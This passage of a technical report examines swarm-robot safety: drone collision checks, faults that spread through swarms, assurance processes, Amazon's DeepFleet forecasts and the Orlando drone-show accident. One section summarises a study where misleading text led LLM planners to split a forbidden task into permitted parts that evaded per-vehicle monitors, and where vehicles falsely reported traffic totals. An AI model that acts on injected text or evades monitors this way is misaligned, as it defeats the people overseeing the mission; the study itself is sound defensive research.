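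The table shows how much of the 43 metres is left. The middle column assumes a larger swarm sharing the same radio channel, so both the checks and the messages take twice as long. The last column uses the slowest broadcast the team recorded.

| | Half-second delays | One-second delays | Slowest broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance when the boxes meet | 43 m | 43 m | 43 m |
| Possible GPS error | −3 m | −3 m | −3 m |
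| Wait for the next check | −5 m | −10 m | −5 m |
| Radio delay | −5 m | −10 m | −28 m |
| Braking by both drones | −5 m | −5 m | −5 m |
| Distance left | 25 m | 15 m | 2 m |
| Lost messages that still leave room | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Chance that one more is lost | 1% | 16% | 40% |

Doubling the delays therefore makes a missed conflict about 16 times as likely. The percentages are for one drone, and these distances are valid only if both drones brake in time.

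Phillips and colleagues derive a rule for how often the drones must broadcast to have five chances before a collision. With T for the four-second horizon and τ for the radio delay, the published rule sets the interval between broadcasts at (T + τ) / 4. The sign appears to be wrong, because under this rule a slower radio would allow the drones to broadcast less often. The paper's own derivation leads to

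interval = (T − τ) / 4

With a delay of 0.5 seconds, the drones can wait up to 0.875 seconds between broadcasts, so broadcasting every half second is enough. With a delay of 2.8 seconds, they would have to broadcast every 0.3 seconds, which would add traffic to a radio channel that is already too slow.

Computing power is much less of a constraint. Phillips and colleagues calculate from the first flights' timings that a Raspberry Pi could check boxes from a swarm of up to 3,968 drones. Comparisons were slower in the later flights, which would reduce the limit to about 630. They stress that the radio would fail long before the swarm reached such a size.

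### Could the check guard a learned policy?

The check needs only position and velocity, so it could run alongside any policy. But it would immediately stop the learned swarms described above. Two hovering drones set off the alarm when they are less than 3 metres apart, and Choi and colleagues' drones typically flew with about 1.4 metres between the closest pair. A drone following another needs even more space. At 2 metres per second, the follower's box reaches 8 metres ahead, so it would have to stay 11 metres behind the leader to avoid an alarm.

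Learned policies can also manoeuvre much more sharply than the motion model allows for. Batra and colleagues' real drones reached 4 metres per second and accelerated at up to 7 metres per second squared. If such a drone is hovering when its policy suddenly sends it sideways, it leaves the 1.5-metre allowance after about 0.66 seconds. Its neighbours may be relying on a box that is one second old, and in that time the drone can move 2.9 metres from where it was hovering.

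Including every manoeuvre a drone could make would remedy this, but the swarm would be too sparse for most purposes. A hovering drone that can accelerate in any direction to 4 metres per second can travel almost 15 metres in four seconds. With the GPS allowance, two hovering drones would have to be 33 metres apart.

A braking check like the one in model predictive shielding needs less space. It only has to allow for what the policy might do before the next reliable information arrives, and then for a full stop. With information up to one second old, the drone could move 2.9 metres and then need 1.1 metres to brake. Adding 1.5 metres for GPS error gives 5.5 metres per drone, so two hovering drones would have to be 11 metres apart.

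Most of that distance comes from the radio and GPS. If the drones instead detected one another by LiDAR, with the 0.2-second delay that Choi and colleagues measured, each would travel at most about 0.3 metres before stopping. A spacing of 0.6 metres plus the width of the drones would be enough if the sensors never missed a neighbour, but the scanner cannot detect a drone well below it or one hidden behind a tree. A guard that used LiDAR as well as radio and GPS could allow close spacing when the LiDAR has a clear view and require more room when it does not.

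### When avoidance actions conflict

In the outdoor tests, every drone responded to an alarm by stopping. This prevents two drones from dodging into each other, but it can endanger a drone behind. For example, the designers might replace the single box with a series of smaller ones, each for half a second, so that drones can follow one another more closely. Two drones could then fly in line at 5 metres per second, 4 metres apart. If the front one brakes for a third drone and the rear one learns of this a second later, the gap will have shrunk to 1.5 metres. The rear drone needs 2.5 metres to stop, so it will hit the one in front.

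Phillips and colleagues suggest replacing the stop with planned detours to disrupt the mission less. Detours bring back the problem of the two cars on the bridge, because two drones that meet head-on may both climb. A fixed rule could help, such as having the lower-numbered drone climb and the other descend, but each drone still has to know that a conflict exists and which drone it is meeting. With 40% of messages lost, one drone may dodge while the other stays on course.

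A swarm that has stopped also needs a safe way to start again. In the tests, a person at the ground station could send the all-clear, and the drones returned to a mission that had no conflicts. A learned policy that caused the alarm would resume from almost the same positions, so it might well repeat the mistake.

The check also lets a drone continue when it receives nothing. *General Collaborative Intelligence* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that share sensor data, recommends that a machine fall back on its own sensors when shared information arrives too late to be useful. The drones in these tests had no sensors for detecting their neighbours, so their only fallback would have been to stop. But if each drone stopped whenever one of its seven neighbours had been silent for three rounds, it would spend about 37% of its flight hovering, even with every drone working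 normally.

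## Faults that spread through a swarm, and how swarm behaviour is assured

Engineers often expect swarms to be robust because, after some failures, the remaining robots can carry on. But in experiments with robots that have to move as a group, a robot that had only partly failed held the others back, and the risk of this grows with the size of the swarm.

### Ten robots and a beacon

Bjerknes and Winfield (2013), in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tested the expectation on ten e-pucks, which are small wheeled laboratory robots. The robots had to reach an infrared beacon together, and each followed the same hand-written rules:

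- Turn away from any robot that is too close.
- After 2.5 seconds without having to do so, turn towards the estimated centre of the swarm, judged from the other robots' flashing infrared lights.
- Keep a slightly larger distance from other robots when the beacon's light is visible.

The beacon's light reaches the robots at the front, which shade those behind. The difference in spacing makes the whole group drift towards the beacon at about 12 centimetres a minute. No robot can locate the beacon, because its sensor registers only whether the light reaches it. The drift requires at least five robots and is emergent, meaning that it arises from their interactions and is not written into any robot's program.

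Bjerknes and Winfield then disabled one or two robots and measured how long the others took to leave them behind, with ten runs for each kind of failure.

| Failure | Average time to leave the failed robots behind |
|---|---|
| None (time to cover the same distance) | 328 seconds |
| One robot completely dead | 387 seconds |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 seconds |
| One robot with dead motors only | 879 seconds |
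| Two robots with dead motors only | 1,279 seconds, in the six runs that reached the beacon |

A robot that fails completely is only an obstacle, but one that loses just its motors still flashes its lights, so its neighbours treat it as part of the swarm and keep turning back towards it. With two such robots, the swarm broke down completely in four of the ten runs, and in the others up to three healthy robots stayed behind.

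Winfield and Nembrini (2005) had predicted this in *Safety in Numbers* for a similar swarm whose robots stay together by radio. They examined what each of six faults would do if it occurred in one robot or a few.

| Fault | Effect on a moving swarm |
|---|---|
| Motors | The robot anchors the swarm |
| Radio | The robot wanders off, and the others avoid it |
| Avoidance sensors | The robot may hit obstacles or the target |
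| Beacon sensor | Almost none |
| Control system | At worst, the robot stops and anchors the swarm |
| Everything | The robot becomes an obstacle, the mildest outcome for the swarm |

Across five swarm behaviours, only six of the 30 combinations of fault and behaviour were serious, so Winfield and Nembrini still consider the swarm robust. They also argue that a fully distributed swarm has no common-mode failure point. This claim is too strong, because their analysis covers random faults in single robots and leaves out design errors, which identical robots share.

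### When more robots help and when they hurt

Suppose a task needs at least k of N robots, and each works with probability p, independently of the rest. The chance of success is

R = Σ C(N, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)^(N − i), summed from i = k to N

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots from N. If 90 of 100 robots must work and each does with probability 0.95, the swarm succeeds about 99% of the time. On average five robots fail, and it can spare ten.

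Now suppose that one stuck robot is enough to anchor the group, and that each robot sticks with probability 0.01. The swarm succeeds only if none of them sticks:

R = (1 − 0.01)^N

| Robots | Success if 90% must work | Success if none may stick |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 90% |
| 20 | 92% | 82% |
| 50 | 96% | 61% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% |

Adding robots helps in the middle column but hurts in the last, even though each robot in the last column is five times less likely to fail. Winfield and Nembrini's version of the second model also subtracts the chance that every robot fails completely. If each robot has a 10% chance of failing completely and a 0.1% chance of sticking, the best swarm has three or four robots. They warn against taking this number literally, since emergent behaviour usually needs more robots.

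A real swarm can sometimes break free, so Bjerknes and Winfield added what they call self-repair. Their swarm's speed v falls as robots join, while its diameter d grows:

v = C / √N and d = D√N

where C and D are constants. A failed robot is on average half a diameter from the rear of the swarm, so the time to leave it behind is

t = d / 2v = (D / 2C) × N

With ten robots this took 879 seconds, or about 88 seconds per robot in the swarm. The model assumes that each robot breaks down once every eight hours on average, and that the swarm can free itself as long as no more than a tenth of its robots have failed. Putting these figures into the k-out-of-N formula gives:

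| Robots | Time to break free | Expected breakdowns in that time | Breakdowns it can survive | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 0.3 | 1 | 97% |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 1.2 | 2 | 89% |
| 40 | 59 minutes | 4.6 | 4 | 51% |
| 100 | 2 hours 26 minutes | 26 | 10 | under 0.1% |

A swarm that doubles in size can survive twice as many breakdowns but is likely to have roughly four times as many, because there are twice as many robots and each has twice as long to fail. With more reliable robots, this becomes a problem only at larger swarm sizes. If the robots ran for 24 hours between breakdowns, a swarm of 70 would be about as reliable as a swarm of 20 is now.

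The trend is more trustworthy than the exact sizes. The one-tenth rule comes from tests with ten robots, the eight-hour figure comes from other makes of robot, and the model treats every breakdown as the worst kind. The model also applies only to robots that depend on one another. If each robot can do the job alone, as when robots search separate rooms, a stuck robot mostly gets in the way.

### Finding the faulty robot

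Bjerknes and Winfield conclude that large swarms need something like an immune response, in which robots detect and deal with faulty neighbours. Millard (2016), in *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems*, likewise notes that adding robots does not solve the problem of partial failures.

Many fault-detection methods use a time-out, according to Oğuz, Garone and colleagues (2025) in *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms*. A robot that does not answer a message in time counts as failed. This detects robots that have failed completely but misses a robot whose motors have failed while its radio still works, which does more harm than a completely failed one.

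Watching what a neighbour does is more promising. In Millard's approach, a robot uses internal models to predict a neighbour's behaviour and compares the prediction with what it observes. *Bugs with Features* (2025) describes robots that estimate their neighbours' speed by sight and mark a slow one as faulty, so the neighbour doesn't have to report anything. But a robot may also be slow because it is waiting its turn, and false alarms add up in a large swarm. If each of 100 robots checks six neighbours every second and one check in 10,000 wrongly finds a fault, the swarm produces a false alarm about every 17 seconds.

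The remedy for a fault depends on its type, so detecting that a robot is faulty isn't enough. The other robots should leave a stuck robot behind, but they may only need to ignore the readings of one with a bad sensor. O'Keeffe (2019), in *Immune-Inspired Fault Diagnosis for Robot Swarms*, found that earlier methods did not diagnose the type of fault. Another option is to service robots before they fail. In *Anticipating Degradation* (2025), this did at least as well as waiting for faults in almost all the cases tested, though it can only help with faults that develop gradually.

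Some faults come and go, such as a GPS error near tall buildings. Oğuz and colleagues propose a remedy for swarms that organise themselves into a hierarchy under a temporary leader. Each robot prepares a backup route for the leader's messages before any fault occurs, and compares the position information that arrives by the two routes. If the difference is much more probable under a fault than under ordinary noise, the robot uses the backup route until the fault clears. In tests with formations of 20 robots, this kept intermittent faults from disrupting the formation, but the tests assumed that the leader had no faults.

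### One robot with false information

A robot that sends false messages can do more damage than one that stops, because other robots pass its errors on. Suppose ten robots need to agree on the distance to a target. Nine start with the correct estimate of 20 metres, and every second each of them replaces its estimate with the average of all ten. The tenth is faulty and always reports 120 metres. The other nine estimates rise to 30 metres after one second and about 85 after ten. Eventually all ten robots agree on 120 metres, which is wrong by 100.

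A larger swarm only delays this. With 100 robots, the honest ones have moved 63% of the way to the false value after 100 rounds. Taking the median instead of the average would protect against a single false report here, but not against a majority of false reports. A robot that hears from only one neighbour has no other report to compare with that neighbour's. The result is the same whether the false value comes from a broken sensor or an attacker, although an attacker can choose a value that looks plausible.

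### Violations that no single robot can detect

A swarm can break a rule even if every robot in it works correctly and sends truthful data. Suppose four vehicles may each transmit up to 500 bytes, and the group may transmit up to 900 in total to avoid being noticed. If each sends 300, all four are within their own limits but the total is 1,200. No vehicle can detect this from its own records. The robotaxi outages were similar, in that waiting is ordinary for one car but an emergency when hundreds do it at once.

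*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated surveillance mission with three drones and a ground vehicle. Language models did the planning, and conventional controllers did the driving and flying. Misleading text that one drone picked up during the mission led the planners to divide a forbidden task into parts that were each permitted. The mission broke three group rules. Monitors on the individual vehicles detected none of the violations, while a mission-level monitor that combined their reports detected all three and identified the vehicles involved.

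Lost messages make such a monitor dangerous, because a missing report can look like good behaviour. Kekatos and colleagues therefore number the reports to detect losses, and run a clock on the mission computer to detect when a vehicle has gone silent. If evidence is missing, the monitor gives "unknown" instead of "no violation".

| Condition | Ordinary central monitor | Monitor that tracks missing evidence |
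|---|---|---|
| All reports arrive | 3 detected | 3 detected |
| One report is lost | 2 detected, 1 false all-clear | 2 detected, 1 unknown |
| One vehicle is silenced | 1 detected, 2 false all-clears | 1 detected, 2 unknown |

The clock needs a limit on how long a vehicle can stay silent before the monitor flags it. With a two-second limit, the monitor wrongly flagged a vehicle as silent about three times per mission. With a ten-second limit, it raised no false alarms but took about nine seconds to detect real jamming. Kekatos and colleagues consider five seconds the best compromise.

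They also tested vehicles that reported sending a total of 800 bytes when they had sent 1,200. The monitor detected this only because an independent radio receiver had measured the true total, since false reports that are consistent with each other cannot be detected from the reports alone.

Checking the reports of 1,000 vehicles took 1.2 milliseconds, so communication is a tighter limit than computation. The outdoor drones lost about 40% of their messages. At that rate, if a verdict needs one report from each of four vehicles, all four would arrive only 13% of the time unless the vehicles resent lost reports. Kekatos and colleagues' system resends lost messages. When they dropped 10% of messages on real messaging software, all 1,000 test events still arrived, but the median delay rose from 3.7 to 42 milliseconds.

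The monitor gave no false all-clears largely because of its design, and Kekatos and colleagues do not present this result as an estimate of accuracy in the field. The planners were not trained by MARL, but the monitor needs only reports of what the vehicles do, so it could also check a learned swarm. It can check only the group rules that someone has written down, and someone must also decide what the swarm should do when the monitor returns "unknown".

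### AERoS and the cloakroom swarm

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, propose a process for writing such rules and gathering evidence that a swarm follows them. They adapted it from AMLAS, a guide to assuring machine-learning components. Their example is a swarm that stores and fetches coats in a public cloakroom, at events with 50 to 10,000 guests. The process has six stages, and developers can return to earlier ones when they find a problem:

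1. **Scope.** The developers describe the robots, the surroundings and the intended group behaviour. They identify hazards for the whole swarm, such as robots blocking a critical path.
2. **Safety requirements.** They turn the hazards into measurable limits for normal operation, for operation with faults and for the worst case. A safety engineer reviewed the cloakroom limits, and the team checked all but one in a simulation of a laboratory 4 metres square.
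3. **Data.** They specify the test conditions, including floor slopes, faults and the number of repeats, and what each robot may know. A cloakroom robot can exchange data only within 5 metres.
4. **Behaviour.** They choose rules for the individual robots, by hand or with an optimisation method, and test whether the desired group behaviour emerges.
5. **Verification.** They check the behaviour against every requirement. Simulated or physical tests suit motor faults, whose physics is hard to model formally. A probabilistic model suits questions such as how long robots stand still.
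6. **Deployment.** They record how reality may differ from the tests, then try the swarm in realistic surroundings with a way to shut all of it down.

Every stage also produces part of an argument, and together these parts form the swarm's safety case. The requirements are the most useful part of the example, because many of them apply to the group:

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Robots standing still outside the delivery area | Under 10% at any time |
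| Increase in stationary robots when half the swarm has motor faults | Under 10% |
| Speed within 3 metres of a guest | Under 0.25 metres per second |
| Robots asking trained staff for help at the same time | Fewer than 5 |
| Robots that one trained person monitors | 5 to 20 |

The limit on simultaneous requests addresses the kind of backlog that stranded robotaxis in San Francisco. The limit on stationary robots does not ensure that exits stay clear, because it doesn't specify where robots may stop. In a swarm of 100, nine robots may stand still, and all nine could be in the same doorway. The emergency shutdown could also block exits, since it leaves every robot where it is.

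Some limits are also impractical to test. The swarm must have fewer than one collision a day at speeds above 0.5 metres per second, and the rate of these collisions must not rise by 0.1% or more when a tenth of the robots lose communication. If the swarm normally has one such collision every ten days, a 0.1% rise would add one collision in 10,000 days, or about 27 years.

Abeywickrama and colleagues leave a full worked example to future work, so the cloakroom case illustrates the process but does not show that following it produces a safe swarm. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) takes its requirements from AERoS and turns to formal models of the swarm. It criticises earlier models for not using simulation data, without which it is hard to know whether a model matches the robots it represents.

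### What changes when the behaviour is learned

AERoS does not cover learning and suggests applying AMLAS to robots that learn. But AMLAS was written for supervised learning from a fixed set of examples, whereas MARL policies generate their own data as they train. The questions about relevance and balance in AMLAS's third stage would therefore have to cover the simulator, the other agents and the faults that occur during training.

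Learning also makes fault analysis harder. Winfield and Nembrini could work out on paper that dead motors would anchor the swarm, because each robot had only three simple behaviours and they knew the rule that kept robots together. A neural network has no such explicit behaviours or rules, so engineers have to create each fault and observe the result. If training never included a stuck neighbour, nothing ensures that the policy will respond well to one. The learned drone followers that Choi and colleagues flew had been rewarded for staying near the group's centre without knowing which drone was leading. A drone that hovered in one place might hold them back much as the stuck e-puck did, though the published flights did not test this.

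*Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) tests PhySwarm, a learned swarm policy, when some robots have failed. In foraging, formation flight or driving, and search and rescue, the remaining robots reorganised and kept the main group structure. The paper presents these as representative tests and offers no worst-case guarantee. It describes the failed robots as lost, which resembles the complete failures that swarms with hand-written controllers tolerate well. A harder test would leave the failed robots stationary but still signalling.

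### Proofs about small teams

Quantitative verification can supply guarantees that tests can't. A program called a probabilistic model checker examines every state of a simplified model and calculates the probability of each outcome. Riley, Calinescu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Quantitative Verification for Assured Multi-Agent Policies*, used one to constrain two simulated robots that patrol a nuclear plant. The robots had to visit each of six rooms three times, and one room was radioactive. The risk of damage there depended on the route:

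| Way in and out | Time exposed | Risk per visit |
|---|---|---|
| Hallway A both ways | 30 seconds | 0.03 |
| One hallway in, the other out | 34 seconds | 0.04 |
| Hallway D both ways | 46 seconds | 0.07 |

The total risk could not exceed 0.20. Three visits through hallway A add up to 0.09, which is within the limit, while three through hallway D add up to 0.21, which is over it. The model checker found a plan that met this limit and others on battery charge and task completion. The robots then learned in a more detailed simulator, using only the actions that the plan allowed.

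Without these constraints, the robots needed more than 150 of 200 training episodes before they completed the patrol consistently. Their final policy reached the lowest possible risk but used too much battery. The constrained robots learned faster and stayed within the risk limit throughout training.

The difficulty is that the number of combinations grows rapidly with the number of robots. Two robots in six rooms, with four possible visit counts per room (none, one, two, or three or more), give up to 6² × 4⁶ = 147,456 combinations, and ten robots would give about 248 billion. In a later thesis, Riley used at most three robots and did not establish an upper limit, but expected larger teams to be demanding. The tools available to Riley also worked poorly with more than two objectives at once.

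Because the robots in a swarm are interchangeable, a model can record only how many are in each room, rather than where each one is. This reduces the number of ways ten robots can occupy six rooms from about 60 million to 3,003. But such a model can't track how much radiation a particular robot has received, so it is better suited to checking limits on the group than limits on individual robots.

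In the model that Riley and colleagues checked, a robot that chooses to move to another room always arrives, so the proof does not cover a robot that gets stuck on the way. A designer could add such failures by letting each move fail with probability, say, 0.01. The model would then also have to represent how the other robots behave around the stuck one, and for a learned policy that behaviour has to be measured in experiments.

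## Robot fleets in service: warehouses and drone shows

Amazon's warehouses run hundreds of robots on one floor, far more than the two or three for which Riley could calculate guarantees. The warehouses prevent injuries mainly by keeping people off that floor. Drone shows fly 500 or 1,000 aircraft at once and rely on distance to protect the audience. No public evidence shows that either uses MARL. Amazon uses learned forecasts to help plan robot traffic, while show drones follow flight paths that designers prepare in advance.

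### What DeepFleet predicts

Amazon reports that it has deployed a million robots across more than 300 facilities. Some carry shelves of goods to workstations, and others carry packages to chutes. A central coordinator gives each robot its tasks. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper by Amazon Robotics, describes four neural networks that predict how such a fleet will move. Amazon trained each network on between 700,000 and 5 million robot-hours of recordings from its own warehouses. It has billions of hours of such data, according to Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination*.

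The robot-centric model, the most accurate of the four on most measures, makes a one-minute forecast in this way:

1. For each robot, the network receives its last five states and actions, and the nearest 30 robots, 100 floor locations and 100 objects.
2. It gives a probability to each possible next action: drive forward, turn, load, unload or wait.
3. A simple simulator carries out the actions one robot at a time. Each robot reserves the floor locations it needs, and waits if another robot has already reserved one of them.
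4. The new positions become the input for the next step.

Training minimises

loss = −Σ ln p(the action that the robot really took)

If a robot turned left, the loss is 0.22 for a network that gave this turn a probability of 80%, and 2.3 for one that gave it 10%. This trains the network to imitate the existing fleet, but doesn't reward short trips or penalise collisions. The reservation step prevents collisions in the forecasts, so a collision-free forecast is no evidence that robots would avoid collisions on a real warehouse floor.

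Amazon Robotics tested the networks on seven days of data from seven floors. One measure was congestion delay, the share of travel time that robots lose because of other robots. If trips take 100 seconds but would take 80 on an empty floor, the delay is 20%. A forecast with a 3.4% error would then be 19.3% or 20.7%.

| Network | Main input | Parameters | Average position error | Error in congestion delay |
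|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | Each robot's surroundings | 97 million | 8.7 m | 3.4% |
| Robot-floor | Each robot's history and the whole floor | 840 million | 16.1 m | 9.6% |
| Image-floor | The floor as an image | 900 million | 25.0 m | 187% |
| Graph-floor | The floor as a network of locations | 13 million | 10.8 m | 14.2% |

The models differ in size and training data, so the ranking is only a rough guide to the best design. The position errors also understate how far off the predictions are, because the test first aligns the timing of the predicted and real paths as closely as possible. An average error of almost 9 metres may be tolerable for predicting a traffic jam, but it is too large for deciding whether a robot will hit someone.

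### From forecasts to routes

Amazon's accounts of how it uses DeepFleet differ somewhat. The company's announcement reports a 10% improvement in travel time. Durham (2025), in *Amazon using large language models to manage robot fleets*, writes that DeepFleet can already help assign tasks and route robots around congestion, making deployments 10% more efficient. The DeepFleet paper, published the same month, describes these applications as work in progress and measures only forecast accuracy. An undated but apparently later page from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, calls DeepFleet a traffic management system for thousands of robots and repeats the 10% figure for travel time.

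A 10% cut in travel time improves overall efficiency by less than 10%. If a robot spends half its working time travelling, for example, the cut shortens its whole cycle by 5%. To measure how much learning contributes, Amazon would have to compare the old and new planning software on the same floors with similar orders.

Most likely, learned forecasts advise the planning software while the coordinator still issues tasks. The paper also mentions a live controller that decides between two robots competing for one location. None of the accounts describes DeepFleet controlling a robot's motors or brakes.

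Acting on a forecast also changes the traffic. Suppose two aisles can each take 20 robots a minute, and the network predicts 30 in one and 10 in the other. Diverting ten robots prevents the jam, but diverting all 30 puts 40 in the second aisle and jams it. Tests on recorded traffic can't show this effect, and neither can the open-loop tests of the Tennessee signs. A mistake here is a reliability failure that delays orders but injures nobody, as long as no people are on the floor.

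### Safety by separation

In the usual layout, people work at stations along the edge of the floor, and fences and gates keep them away from moving robots. The safety argument requires evidence that the barriers contain the robots, that people can enter only through the gates, and that opening a gate stops the robots in the area. Because none of this depends on how the planning software chooses routes, an operator can replace a hand-written planner with a learned one and keep most of the argument.

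The argument changes when someone walks in to retrieve a dropped item or repair a robot. Every nearby robot must come to rest before the person can reach it. If the two move straight towards each other, the smallest safe distance is

S = p × (t + v/b) + v × t + v²/2b

where p is the person's walking speed, v the robot's speed, t the delay before it brakes and b its braking rate. Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, and the robot drives at 2 metres per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. The distance is 3.3 metres. If the stop command has to come from a central computer and takes a second longer, it becomes 6.9 metres. At half a metre per second, with the short delay, 0.9 metres is enough. Errors in locating the person or the robot would add to all these figures.

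The operator must also show that the system registers a person's presence and that nobody can restart the robots until the person has left. DeepFleet's inputs describe robots, goods and floor locations, but not people. According to the paper, the robot-floor network could take no-go zones as an extra input. Such zones might keep robots away from a repair, but the stop has to work even when the network routes a robot into one.

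### Standards for warehouse robots

*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang et al., 2026) traces two generations of standards. IEC 61508, for safety-related electronics in general, and ISO 10218, for industrial robots, deal with hardware failures and software faults. ISO/TS 15066 covers robots that work beside people, and lists how much force, pressure and energy a human body can tolerate. Driverless industrial trucks, which include many warehouse robots, have their own standard, ISO 3691-4. It generally requires either that the truck detect people in its path or that the operator enclose the area and control access to it.

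IEC 61508 assigns each safety function an integrity level. At level 2, a function in continuous use must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. By the rule of three, showing this from operating experience alone takes 3 million hours without such a failure. A million robots could accumulate those hours in three hours, but the stop function matters when a person is on the floor, and hardly any of the accumulated hours would include one.

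Mälardalen University's *When Machines Work Together* points out that safety standards typically assume deterministic behaviour, whereas learning is probabilistic. Engineers can remove the randomness by freezing a network and having it always choose the most probable action, but they still can't list the situations in which that action will be a bad one. Retraining is also a problem because the version in service may no longer be the one that engineers assessed. AWS, for example, describes DeepFleet as learning continuously.

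The Mälardalen researchers keep learned coordination within fixed rules, which they call safety contracts. In their example, a digger, a loader and a transporter work on a construction site. Only one machine may use a shared resource at a time, the loader may start only when the transporter is present, and any violation shuts down the whole system. Between 20% and 30% of simulated runs broke a rule without the learned strategy, and none did with it. The rules are similar to the floor reservations in a warehouse, but the example is a simulated site with three machines, not a floor with hundreds of robots.

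European law is beginning to set separate rules for learned safety functions. The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires an outside assessment of safety components with self-evolving, machine-learned behaviour. A model that forecasts traffic among fenced-off robots would probably not count as a safety component. It would be much more likely to count if the operator removed the fence and relied on the planner to keep robots away from people.

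### The Orlando accident

Drone shows have no physical barrier above the audience, so they rely on distance, backed by a geofence, a software boundary that the drones should not cross. On 21 December 2024, Sky Elements flew a holiday show with 500 drones at Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. The crowd numbered in the thousands, according to ABC News' *FAA probes holiday drone show accident that injured a boy in Florida*.

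The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes a hurried start. About five drones would not accept their launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi and had all 500 drones connected about five minutes before the show, then restarted the whole fleet and removed two that still showed faults. The layers of drones rose unevenly at lift-off. Drones collided as they moved into the first picture, and many fell. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) reports that one drone hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, and that he needed open-heart surgery.

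The board's final findings, as WDBO's *NTSB* (2026) relates them, include four setup errors:

- The show's centre was about 5 metres from the right place, so the software gave drones the wrong flight paths, and some of these crossed during take-off.
- The heading was off by about 7 degrees, which brought the show about 18 metres closer to the spectators.
- When the crew adjusted the centre, only 498 of the 500 drones received the change.
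- The pilot's laptop still had a geofence buffer of 5 metres, although the company had reduced its standard to 1 metre 12 days earlier.

A shifted centre can make paths cross. In an invented example, ten drones stand in a row at positions 1 to 10, but the software places the row at 6 to 15 and gives each drone the nearest free starting point. The drones at 6 to 10 go straight up, and the other five have to fly past them as they climb to reach 11 to 15.

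A small heading error in a drone show can move distant drones a long way from their planned positions. Turning the show by 7 degrees moves a point 150 metres from the pivot by about 18 metres. A drone that loses power at a height of 100 metres while moving at 5 metres per second travels about 23 metres horizontally before it lands, ignoring air resistance. It would not reach spectators 30 metres from the planned show, but an 18-metre shift towards them would leave them only 12 metres away and within its reach.

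The geofence gave less protection than it should have because it had rotated with the show, so the fence and the flight paths shared a common cause of failure. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, the rotation brought the fence too close to the audience, and the outdated buffer reduced the safety area further.

### The missing check

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to position the show's centre over the launch site. That finding is accurate but narrow, because the investigators also found that Sky Elements had no formal process for a second person to verify the critical settings. The company told the NTSB that it had since added setup time, pilot training and a pre-launch check by a chief pilot or second-in-command. These changes did not come from NTSB recommendations.

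Software could make the same check before take-off by comparing the drones' average GPS position with the expected centre of the launch grid. If each position had an independent error of 1.5 metres, the average of 500 would be accurate to about 7 centimetres. Some GPS errors affect every drone alike and don't average out, but a 5-metre offset should still be detectable. The direction of the rows would reveal a wrong heading. The software could then keep the drones disarmed until someone resolved the mismatch.

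After the collisions, the pilot let the remaining drones finish the show, judging this safer than pausing it and recovering them in mid-air, which would have taken several steps. The drones finished without further incident. Warehouse robots can stop where they are, but there may be no equally safe way to stop several hundred drones that have already left their planned positions.

Strong wind, like a setup error, can bring down many drones at once. In Melbourne in July 2023, a swarm of 500 drones lost more than 400, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* (2025). DroneXL (2025) reports that strong wind caused the accident and that the crew had never checked the wind speed at altitude. The bureau recommended that the software's manufacturer add visual and audio alerts for abnormal conditions.

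At the Vivid Sydney festival in 2026, 89 of 1,000 drones fell, and six landed on boardwalks and a bridge, according to Cove, in *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash*. A witness quoted in Australian Aviation's *Earth-Bound* saw drones land within metres of people. The bureau opened an investigation, so the accident can't yet be attributed to wind, setup or any other cause.

### What onboard avoidance would have changed

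Learned swarm policies generally steer each drone using the positions of its neighbours, so such a policy might have prevented some of the mid-air collisions in Orlando, but it would have done little about the other errors.

| Error in Orlando | Likely effect of onboard collision avoidance |
|---|---|
| Centre 5 metres off | Fewer collisions, if the drones detected one another in time |
| Heading 7 degrees off | None, because drones can keep perfect spacing in the wrong place |
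| Two drones without the new centre | Some protection for their neighbours |
| Outdated geofence buffer | None |

If the show is already 18 metres too close to the crowd, a drone that swerves to avoid a neighbour could move even closer to the audience. The existing setup checks would therefore still be necessary, and learned control would add more.

### One pilot and 500 drones

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates small drones under Part 107, which forbids one person from flying several drones at once without a waiver. Sky Elements had a waiver, but the FAA suspended it after the accident, DroneXL (2025) reports. The FAA says it later suspended a remote pilot's licence for multiple safety violations during the show. US rules also forbid flying a small drone so close to another aircraft that it creates a collision hazard, as the NTSB noted after an unrelated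 accident.

Further limits apply to flights over people. For one category of drone, an impact must not cause a more severe injury than a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds (about 15 joules) of kinetic energy would. The Orlando drones weighed about 1 kilogram, so they would reach 15 joules after falling about 1.5 metres. Shows with such drones have to keep the audience out of the area beneath them.

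A scripted show suits this kind of approval because an operator can check the whole flight in advance. For 500 drones, a computer can calculate the distance between all 124,750 pairs at every moment of the script. A learned policy has no script to check, because each drone's path depends on the wind and on what the neighbouring drones do. A simulation covers only the conditions that someone thought to simulate.

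Learned control also makes supervision harder. In a scripted show, any drone far from its assigned position has a problem, and the ground station can raise an alarm. When a drone with a learned controller suddenly turns, it may have a failing motor or it may be avoiding a neighbour. The pilot would need alarms based on something other than the planned path, such as a drone's distance from the crowd. Those alarms would catch an error like the one in Orlando only if someone surveyed the edge of the crowd independently of the show's own centre and heading.

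## What the research benchmarks test, compared with field conditions

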